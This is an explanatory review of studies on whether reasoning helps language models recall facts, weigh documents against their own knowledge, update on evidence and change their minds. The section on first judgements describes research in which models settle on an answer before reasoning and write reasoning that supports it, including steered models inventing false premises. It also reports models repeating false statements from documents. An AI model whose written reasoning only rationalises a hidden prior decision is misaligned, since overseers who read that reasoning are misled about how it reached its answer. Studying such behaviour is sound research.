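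In one experiment on how the retrieval works, *Thinking to Recall* replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Filler helped up to about 2,048 tokens, and performance declined at 4,096 and beyond. Each filler token gives the network another pass over the question, and those passes retrieve information already in the parameters. The dots that Wei and colleagues tried in 2022 had no such effect, perhaps because those models had no training in long reasoning.

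The content of the reasoning also helped. Without reasoning, Gemini gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. It answered correctly when the researchers gave it the related facts from its own reasoning, after removing the statements that disclosed the answer. This method can fail because the model may invent the related facts. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of the traces whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Part of that gap arises because harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between traces for the same question.

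Training can also bring a model closer to its limit. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 45.2% to 60.1%. Reinforcement learning on other TriviaQA questions raised the score further, to 70.0%. On SimpleQA the same training moved the score only from 3.5% to 4.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Better recall probably helps little there because the model has little stored about most SimpleQA answers.

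These results are consistent with the flat curves because most of them compare reasoning with no reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues' main experiment compares long reasoning with even longer reasoning. In a side experiment, they compared thinking with almost no thinking. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% to 41.4% with an average of 477 reasoning tokens, and its rate of wrong answers fell by 9.6 percentage points. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went from 3.8% to 3.3%. When a model contains the facts, a few hundred reasoning tokens seem to be enough to retrieve most of those that reasoning can retrieve.

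### Later tests on more facts and newer models

The 14 models date from 2025, and each question set had fewer than a thousand questions. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked five open models about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right and as unknown if fewer than 25% were.

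On a subset of 150,001 facts, they varied the effort setting of gpt-oss-120B:

| Effort | Mean reasoning tokens | Known facts, Arabic | Known facts, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 359 | 14.6% | 23.2% |
| High | 1,420 | 16.1% | 22.9% |

In Arabic, using about 20 times the tokens added 4.6 points, and two thirds of that gain came in the first step. The gain at high effort may be overstated, since 48.9% of the high-effort samples ran out of tokens before reaching an answer and Aijaz and colleagues had to exclude many of those facts. The model also reasoned about twice as long on unknown facts as on known ones. In every model, at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens used on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. The definition of an unknown fact guarantees a high percentage, but not one so close to 100%.

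Wrong answers from gpt-oss-120B fell from 80.8% of the Arabic questions at low effort to 73.6% at high effort, whereas the smaller gpt-oss-20b gave many more wrong answers when it reasoned longer. The difference is probably because gpt-oss-120B declined only 1.3% of the questions at low effort, so there were almost no refusals that longer reasoning could turn into errors. The rise in wrong answers that Zhao and colleagues found may therefore depend on telling models to answer only when sure.

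Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the unknown facts are missing from the models. For 91% to 98% of these facts, none of eight samples gave the right answer. Models from different developers also lacked largely the same facts, which would be expected if their shared training data hardly covered them. The test can't rule out that the models store some of these facts but fail to recall them when asked, because it did not show them the source passages as *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* did. Missing knowledge is still more likely here than with GPT-5 and popular Wikipedia pages, because the facts are obscure and the models are mid-sized open ones.

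*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tested newer commercial models by asking them to list everything they knew about a subject instead of answering fixed questions. Giordano and Razniewski checked the statements against Wikipedia and web documents, and scored each model from 0 to 1 for accuracy and completeness. At low, medium and high effort, GPT-5.4 scored 0.378, 0.403 and 0.398, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.374, 0.404 and 0.384.

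Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, with its F1 score rising from 0.286 at low effort to 0.438 at high effort. It stated 30.6% of the facts in the documents at high effort, up from 17.2%, but the share of its statements that the documents supported fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. It returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects at low effort, compared with 15 at high effort. Giordano and Razniewski attribute the gain mainly to a greater willingness to assert things, which also drove most of the changes in wrong answers among the 2025 models.

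### Questions that a model can already answer

Accuracy also stays flat when a model needs no further computation. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models on simple questions, most of them spread over 72 subjects, and on hard puzzles and competition mathematics. One simple question asks for the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. Several of the models can run with or without thinking.

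| Model | Simple questions, thinking off | Simple questions, thinking on | Thinking tokens per simple question | Hard problems, thinking off | Hard problems, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 | 14.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 | 18.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 | 32.1% | 58.3% |

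Much of this contrast comes from how Aggarwal and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a general question only if another model, Llama 4 Maverick, gave the expected answer in all eight attempts, which left other capable models little room to improve. They kept a type of puzzle only if a small model with thinking beat a much larger one without it by more than 10 points. The benchmark therefore shows that both kinds of question exist, but not how often users ask each kind.

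On simple questions, the amount of reasoning did not depend on difficulty. Models wrote more for numerical answers, even when the number was a plain fact, and each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens.

Both this test and Zhao and colleagues' included Qwen3-8B. Thinking helped it on the hard problems here and on FRAMES, where its accuracy rose from 8.3% to 17.0%, but made little difference on the simple questions or on SimpleQA. It was already right on about 96% of the simple questions before thinking, and on less than 4% of SimpleQA with or without thinking. A search engine would have helped it far more on SimpleQA than a larger thinking budget.

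## Evidence in the prompt against the model's own knowledge

Search helps a model only if the model uses the results. Models usually do, and the gain can be very large. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models of the time on 1,294 factual questions, with and without a document containing the answer. GPT-4o answered 46.7% correctly without the document and 94.1% with it. On questions drawn from news articles of March 2024, its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 97.1%.

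In Bayesian terms, the model's parameters supply the prior and the document supplies the weight of evidence. An ideal reader would add the two on the log-odds scale. Language models combine them more roughly, and whether the answer follows the model's knowledge or the document depends on how well the model knows the fact, how plausible the document is and what the user asked for.

### When the answer stands in the text

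Reasoning may add little when the answer is already in the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey et al., 2025) tested this by switching thinking on and off in eight Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The tests included 420 SQuAD 2.0 questions about short passages, and for half of the questions the passage contains no answer. A needle-in-a-haystack test hid one fact in a long text. SimpleQA, which provides no document, tested recall.

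| Model | SQuAD 2.0, off | SQuAD 2.0, on | Needle, off | Needle, on | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 92.6% | 97.7% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.1% | 75.7% | 97.7% | 97.4% | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 70.2% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.1% | 71.0% | 99.7% | 97.7% | 12.8% | 15.0% |

Zhang and colleagues call the benefit of thinking negligible. On SQuAD, it changed the eight models' accuracy by between −4.5 and +6.0 points, with an average of +1.25. With 420 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so most of these changes are hard to tell from chance. The largest model wrote about ten times as many words with thinking on and scored two points lower.

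Thinking left scores on the needle test flat because the largest model was already right 99.7% of the time. On SQuAD, the same model got more than a quarter of the questions wrong both with and without thinking, although the passage contained everything it needed. Unless the reference answers or the scoring were at fault, these were real errors that thinking did not fix.

Thinking also barely improved recall of a single fact, as in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Questions whose answer is a list of facts are a partial exception. In *ListQA* (2026), thinking raised every model's score on these questions, but the models that used the most extra tokens did not gain the most.

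Thinking helps when the prompt contains the facts but not the answer. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B questions such as which date falls 3,674 days after 26 February 1068. These questions are compute-limited because the model has to count through leap years. Thinking raised accuracy from 32.2% to 52.5%, and from 8.7% to 45.4% when the interval was three times as long.

*MemoReason* (2026) shows the same division. It tested two versions of the open model OLMo-3 7B on documents rewritten with fictitious names. On questions that needed arithmetic, reasoning about time or other inference, the ordinary version failed 1,634 times and the thinking version 994 times. On questions that only required extracting a fact from the document, they failed 130 and 123 times. Their different training may explain part of the gap on the harder questions. *LIR³AG* (2025) also reports markedly better results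 from reasoning models on questions that require combining information from several retrieved passages.

### How far a document can move an answer

A document that contradicts what the model has learned is a harder test. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that begins "Harry hugged Voldemort" and then asks how friendly Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are. The model has learned a great deal about those two characters, which should affect its answer. If the prompt says "Susie hugged Alia" instead, the model has almost nothing to go on except that sentence.

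They measure the effect of a context c on a question q by how far it changes the probabilities of the possible answers a:

$$\psi(c,q)=\sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)}$$

They call this the persuasion score. The baseline p(a | q) is an average over the contexts in the test. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Slovenia?", only two answers are possible, and the baseline gives Ljubljana a probability of 0.9. A false sentence that lowers this to 0.2 has a persuasion score of 1.36. A true sentence that raises it to 0.99 has a score of only 0.07, because the baseline was already high.

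The average persuasion score over many contexts is the question's susceptibility, which equals the mutual information between the context and the answer.

Du and colleagues computed these scores for six small open models, using 122 kinds of fact and a mixture of real and invented names. In one model with 6.9 billion parameters, answers about real names were significantly harder to sway than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility correlated weakly (−0.23) with how often the name and the answer appeared together in the training data. Answers about familiar facts seldom shifted far, while answers about unfamiliar facts shifted a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, later refined the score to measure how far a context shifts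 the answers toward a particular target.

Wu and colleagues replaced the answer in each document with a wrong one. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly without the document, it gave the document's wrong answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus, the most resistant of the six models, did so 31.3% of the time. The models were less likely to accept more extreme errors. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document (the correct figure is 30 mg). It changed its answer to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but answered 20 mg when the document gave 3 or 300 mg.

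The models also followed documents less when they were surer of their own answer. For every 10 points of extra token probability on that answer, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. For an ideal reader, most of the drop would come after its confidence in its own answer passed 90%. Suppose only the model's answer and the document's are possible, and the document is 20 times likelier to give an answer if that answer is right. A reader who gives its own answer 50% should end up giving the document's answer 95%. One who starts at 90% should end up at 69%, and one who starts at 99% should end up at 17%. A straight line through ten bins cannot show this bend, so the slopes can't be used to judge whether models stick to their near-certain answers as much as they should.

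Wu and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% by using token probabilities to choose between its answers with and without the document. They ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers given under the same condition, and kept the higher-ranked answer. This took one extra short answer and no extra reasoning. However, the model kept its own wrong answer despite a correct document in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%. The accuracy gain shows that GPT-4o's probabilities contained information about which source to trust that its answers did not reflect.

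### False documents and newer models

Those models date from 2024. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, the independent researcher Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five later ones on 450 questions, such as who directed a given film. He added one false sentence to the prompt, for example by naming the wrong director. In one condition, the sentence came before the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user then reported that a new source disagreed. For 100 questions, he also told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of false answers that each model adopted.

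| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly, so it often repeated a falsehood on questions it could answer correctly without the document. The sentence need not have changed its estimate of the truth, because a user who puts a statement before a question may well want the answer taken from the statement, and the last column shows that GPT-5.5 could still give its own answer when asked for it.

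The strength of the prior mattered mainly after the model had committed to an answer. In that case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 95.3% of its answers about obscure subjects and 71.7% of those about well-known ones. When the false sentence appeared alone, it abandoned 100% and 98.7%, respectively.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash follow a false document over their own knowledge with thinking off and on, using 200 questions in three conditions. Claude followed the document 284 times with thinking off and 262 times with it on, out of about 600 responses each, while Gemini's count rose from 286 to 298. One condition told the models to answer only from the document, and every model complied at least 95% of the time. Without that condition, Claude followed the document roughly 90 times out of 400 with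 thinking off and 70 with it on. Chance alone might produce a drop about that large, and Gemini's rise is smaller still.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly recited what they knew, and the instruction determined how they used it, which may explain why thinking changed so little. One document listed the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Whether the user reported a source that disagreed or told Claude to rely on its own knowledge, Claude wrote out the same three facts: he is an amateur astronomer, he co-discovered a comet in 1965, and he teaches the guitar. It accepted "politician" in the first case and rejected it in the second. Across 71 pairs of opposite answers to the same question, the reasoning was nearly as similar (0.784) as it was between matching answers (0.817), while unrelated questions scored 0.140.

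Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that writing a rationale before answering made models rely more on the passage. This helped when the answer was supposed to come from the passage and hurt when it was supposed to come from memory. They also found much weaker resistance to contradicting passages than Jeripity Venkata did. GPT-5.2, told to use only its own knowledge, scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it, even though it wrote an explanation before each choice. The passages probably account for much of the difference between the two studies. Sun and colleagues took theirs from collections of questions with two defensible answers, so the model faced a paragraph of realistic argument instead of a single sentence. When they made the contradicting passage implausible, accuracy rose to 71.8%.

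Reasoning does not often lead models back to a memorised answer. When the OLMo-3 models failed on *MemoReason*'s fictitious rewrites of real documents, they gave the original document's answer in only 0.5% to 3.7% of the failures, depending on question type. On the questions that required reasoning, the rate was 1.0% for the thinking version and 2.5% for the ordinary one. Familiar names still helped, since both versions did worse on the rewrites than on the originals.

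### Evidence that accumulates

A prompt can also contain many small pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. Suppose it lists the results of coin flips and asks for the probability that the next one is heads. Before seeing any flips, the model gives heads 0.70, perhaps because "heads" is the more common word in its training text. The usual Bayesian treatment describes this prior by its average m, here 0.70, and its strength k, the number of flips it is worth. After h heads in n flips, the estimate is

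$$\frac{km+h}{k+n}$$

Suppose the coin actually lands heads 30% of the time.

| Flips in the prompt | Estimate, prior worth 20 flips | Estimate, prior worth 200 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The prior and the flips have equal weight when n equals k, and beyond that the flips have more. Each flip matters less than the one before, and with the weaker prior the hundredth moves the estimate by at most half a percentage point. Reasoning tokens can help the model count the heads and do the division, but after that there is nothing left to compute. *BayesBench* (2026) gives models the flips one message at a time and includes the running totals in its final message, so that a counting error is not mistaken for an updating error.

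Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found a pattern similar to the one in the table. Models often started with a biased expectation, then updated it broadly as Bayes' rule requires. When they deviated from the rule, the cause was usually a miscalibrated prior rather than a faulty update. The flips in the prompt also had more influence than an explicit statement of how biased the coin was. For a model like the one in the table, the way to improve a poor estimate after ten flips is therefore to provide more flips or start with a better prior.

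Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using a stricter test, the martingale property. The formula above satisfies it at every step. If a model gave heads a probability of 0.70, then moved to 0.80 after a head or 0.60 after a tail, its expected next estimate would be 0.74, so its 0.70 would not be coherent. Falck and colleagues found violations of the property in the models they tested.

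Both results can be right, because a model's estimates can move in the right direction by about the right amount, as Gupta and colleagues observed, and still fail an exact test of coherence. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) improved models' updating by training them to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

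### When the evidence is there and the answer is still wrong

Documents are harder to interpret than coin flips, and a model can have all the evidence it needs and still answer wrongly. In *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to search for documents and reason about them, then tested it on questions that require several facts. They used another language model to judge whether the documents and reasoning were enough to derive the correct answer. By this measure, they were enough in 48% of the wrong answers on one set of questions and 31% on another.

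Those shares are probably too high. When the researchers read such cases themselves, they judged that just over half lacked some necessary evidence, which would lower the figures to roughly 23% and 15%. In one of the remaining errors, the model was asked which of two films had the director who was born first. It found birth years of 1936 and 1923 and chose the director born in 1936.

Larger models can fail in this way when the evidence looks absurd. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, and gave it passages rewritten to be implausible, such as one attributing the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower than with passages that agreed with its prior knowledge. That knowledge interfered even though the passage determined the correct answer.

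Models can also make the opposite error and treat weak evidence as decisive. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 abandoned correct answers more often when just one of three retrieved passages was wrong. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models disregarded what they had learned in over 60% of cases when a passage preceded the question, whether or not the passage was relevant. Irrelevant details can also cause errors in long reasoning, and forecasters can give a rumour too much weight when a news article repeats it.

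Adding documents does not reliably help. Wu and colleagues added four documents to the original one, chosen for their similarity to the question. This reduced how often GPT-4o followed wrong documents from 58.2% to 38.3%. But it also reduced how often Claude Opus followed the correct document when its own answer had been wrong, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

### Decisive for whom

An ideal reader would weigh the lease's dog clause by its likelihood ratio, which came from facts about leases. A model instead gives the clause a weight learned in training, which depends on the kind of text, its position and the accompanying instruction. For GPT-5.5, the odds of repeating a false sentence were about 60 to 1 in favour when the sentence stood alone and about 15 to 1 against when the user asked for the model's own knowledge, although the evidence was of the same quality in both cases.

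So a probability of 0.99 after reading a document does not establish that the document decided the answer, but changing the evidence can test this. Suppose clause 14 of a tenant's lease requires two months' notice. If "two" is changed to "three", a model that is reading the clause will change its answer. If the original clause is then restored and a forum post is added claiming that one month is always enough, the answer should hardly move. A model that passes both tests is answering from the clause. If it ignores the altered clause or adopts the forum post's claim, the 0.99 should not be trusted, and the simplest thing to try is an instruction about which source to believe. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, one such instruction changed the answers far more than switching on thinking did.

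## First judgements that persist through the reasoning

A probability can also stay flat because the model settled on an answer before it started to reason, and then wrote reasoning that supports it. The traces in which gpt-oss-20b proposed a date and then kept recalling it looked like examples of this. But a trace shows only when a model wrote an answer down, and the model may have settled on it earlier. Researchers examine the network's internal state to look for signs of that earlier choice.

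### Reading an answer before the reasoning starts

As a language model processes each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as whether the model will eventually answer yes or no. Researchers fit the weights on some questions and test the probe on others. The probe can do little calculation itself, so if it predicts well, the activation must already have contained the information.

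Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five small open models that had no special training in long reasoning. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a sentence about sport is plausible, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement follows from some premises. The researchers took the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. They subtracted the average activation for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes". The probe scored each new question by how closely its activation pointed in the direction of this difference.

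The AUC (also called AUROC) measures how well these scores separate future "yes" answers from "no" answers, where 0.5 is chance. It was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 model-task pairs, and five of the six exceptions were on logical deduction. The table shows results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
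| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social judgements | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The final answer was easiest to predict on the tasks where reasoning did not improve accuracy, and hardest where it helped most. On logical deduction, the model probably works out much of the answer as it writes. On anachronisms, about one answer in eight was wrong even with reasoning, and the probe's AUC of 0.999 means it could predict those wrong answers too.

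Cox and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis and made it answer immediately. In 18 of the 20 pairings, at most 20% of the answers changed. But Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers on sports, even though the probe had predicted them with an AUC of 0.956. A probe can therefore predict an answer that still depends on the reasoning.

### Pushing the answer the other way

Activation steering tests whether a direction that predicts the answer also influences it. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation x while the model writes:

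$$x' = x+\alpha\,(\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}})$$

Here μ is the average activation for each answer, and α sets the strength of the push, with a negative α pushing towards "no". A large push in any direction can damage a model until it guesses, which would change about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions, so Cox and colleagues compared their results with equally large pushes in random directions. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers in every pairing.

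The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. In one case, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to call a sentence about him plausible. In other cases, the model stated the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion. In one of these, the model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called a statement saying so implausible. In 108 of 200 sampled answers that had changed, a judge model found both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow.

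Cox and colleagues applied the push at every token, including the final answer, so it may have acted partly on the choice of the word "yes" rather than on an earlier judgement. In the one reasoning model they tried, GPT-OSS 20B, the probes were weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did.

The effect does occur in other reasoning models. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two reasoning models decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on each of two benchmarks. The predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered later. In more than 80% of cases, the prediction before the reasoning matched the one at its end.

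Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. With the strongest push they used in each setting, on 100 examples per direction, the shares were:

| Model | Benchmark | Pushed away from calling a tool | Pushed towards calling a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
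| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it noted the same mismatch but reasoned that the user must want the volume tool, and it set the volume to 100.

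On When2Call, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call changed 62% of its decisions with thinking on and 29% with it off, perhaps because a longer text gives the steering more tokens to act on. When steering away from a tool call did not change the model's decision, the model wrote an average of 477 reasoning tokens instead of 208.

### When a probe detects the next word instead

A probe in the middle of the reasoning can succeed without detecting a decision, because just before a model writes a name, its activation has to contain the information needed to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the signal for the next name from the signal for the final answer using puzzles with several named candidates. They took the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, in reasoning that later reached the right one. They trained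 one probe there to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer.

The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, and the second was right 22.1% of the time, where chance was 18.6%. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B, at 86.7% and 24.0%. A probe predicted the final answer with 85.7% accuracy one token before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but with only 18.2% accuracy sixteen tokens before. Looking only at the 85.7% might have led a researcher to conclude that the model had already decided.

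Han and colleagues then replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The next name changed to the other candidate in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the swap. In these puzzles, the activation before a name mostly controlled the next word and had little effect on the final answer.

The result reversed in a different setting. Han and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, and the probe for the next option mentioned beat it by 23.0. Even before the reasoning mentioned any option, the final-answer probe beat that baseline by 40.2 points. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong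 letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5%. The model, the task, the probe and its positions all differed between the two settings, and an attempt to vary them separately failed because some probes did not train properly.

Han and colleagues' objection matters less for Cox and Esakkiraja's probes, which used activations from before the reasoning, when the model was not about to name a candidate. But those probes may have detected features of the question rather than a decision. For instance, some of the tool-use examples offer no tools, so a probe that detected only the empty list would correctly predict that the model will not call one. The steering results are stronger evidence because they show an effect on the answer. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, likewise treats probe results as only suggestive unless an intervention supports them.

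### Easy questions and hard ones

The remaining evidence supports the narrower claim that when a model can answer a question without working anything out, the answer is often present from the start and the reasoning rarely changes it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found this in much larger reasoning models, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer, and by asking another model to read the text so far.

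On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before a reader of the text could. In 215 of 522 traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% at every step. In one of these traces, the model was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. On the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, where the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer, all three predictions started near chance and improved together.

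Some easy questions also produced real changes of mind. On a question about Python syntax, DeepSeek-R1 first reached the answer that is correct in Python 2, with a probe confidence of 90%, then noticed that the question specified Python 3 and switched. Phrases that signal a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a return to an earlier step appeared 4.5 times per 100 steps in traces where the probe was not confident throughout, compared with 2.0 times in traces where it was. Such phrases are weak evidence that the model is still undecided.

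Most of the early answers were also correct. When Boppana and colleagues took the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%, they kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MMLU.

A model can also reach a wrong answer by reasoning even when its activations contain enough information to reach the right one. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied activations from Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning into a run that had to answer immediately, and sorted them by whether that run answered correctly. They used the sorted activations to build a direction for each question. Turning the model's activation towards that direction raised average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, using about 19 tokens per answer. Full reasoning reached 69% and used 197 tokens per answer.

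However, Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to sort the activations, and a copied activation can give the right answer to a yes-or-no question by luck. Using a single direction averaged over each task left accuracy at 46%. The experiment shows that some internal state leads to the right answer on most questions, but not that the model had chosen that answer or could find the state without help.

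### Measuring the drift towards a first opinion

Probes require access to activations, which companies seldom give for their commercial models. The Martingale Score of He and colleagues needs only the text. It uses the martingale property, under which a reasoner's present probability should not predict the direction of its next change. For many questions, one records the probability b before a reasoning step and the change Δb after it, then fits a straight line:

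$$\Delta b=\beta_1\,b+\beta_0+\varepsilon$$

The slope β₁ is the score, and ε is whatever the line does not explain. A coherent reasoner has a slope of zero on average. With a positive slope, high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues treat as belief entrenchment. For example, a model might give these probabilities on four questions:

| Question | Before the step | After the step | Change |
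|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.61 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.83 | +0.03 |

The average starting probability is 0.5 and the average change is zero. Multiplying each question's distance from the average start by its change and adding up the products gives 0.02. The squared distances add up to 0.20, so the slope is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1.

The score measures drift in a single step, and the drift can compound over several. If every step had a slope of 0.1 and pushed probabilities away from 0.5, an estimate of 0.80 would reach 0.98 after five steps without any new evidence. With a slope of 0.037, it would reach 0.86.

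He and colleagues tested chain-of-thought reasoning in 54 settings, combining six models from 2024 and 2025 with three prompts and three domains. The models forecast real events, predicted whether an AI conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews, and judged opinions from ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their views. Another model, GPT-4o, rated the belief expressed in each reasoning step on a scale from 0 to 1.

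The score was positive in 51 of the 54 settings. It averaged 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 in paper review and 0.103 on ChangeMyView. The three exceptions were all in paper review, with a prompt that told the model to keep to its first view. Prompting for critical thinking hardly helped. Over all the experiments, the score averaged 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with no prompt.

In forecasting, settings with larger Martingale Scores also had worse Brier scores. Settings with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25, while settings with a Martingale Score of about 0.04 did worse. This correlation across settings does not prove that entrenchment caused the errors. He et al. did not find the link in paper review, which they attribute to noisy acceptance decisions.

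### What can distort the score

The judge model is one source of doubt, because it rates how the text sounds. If a model opens with hedges and closes with a firm conclusion, the judge may record a growing belief even though the model would have given the same answer at the start. He et al. compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of two people on about 20 problems each and found correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. But the same change of tone may have influenced the human raters, so their agreement with GPT-4o does not rule out this error.

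Random errors in the ratings would have the opposite effect. If the judge happens to rate a first belief too high, the next rating will tend to be lower, which looks like a move away from the first opinion. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* derives the slope that a perfectly coherent reasoner would then get:

$$\beta_1=\frac{-\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}(b)+\sigma^2}$$

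Here σ² is the variance of the errors and Var(b) that of the true beliefs. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the beliefs and 0.05 for the errors, the slope is −0.0025/0.0425, or about −0.06. Independent random errors therefore cannot explain He and colleagues' positive scores, and the real drift may be larger than they measured.

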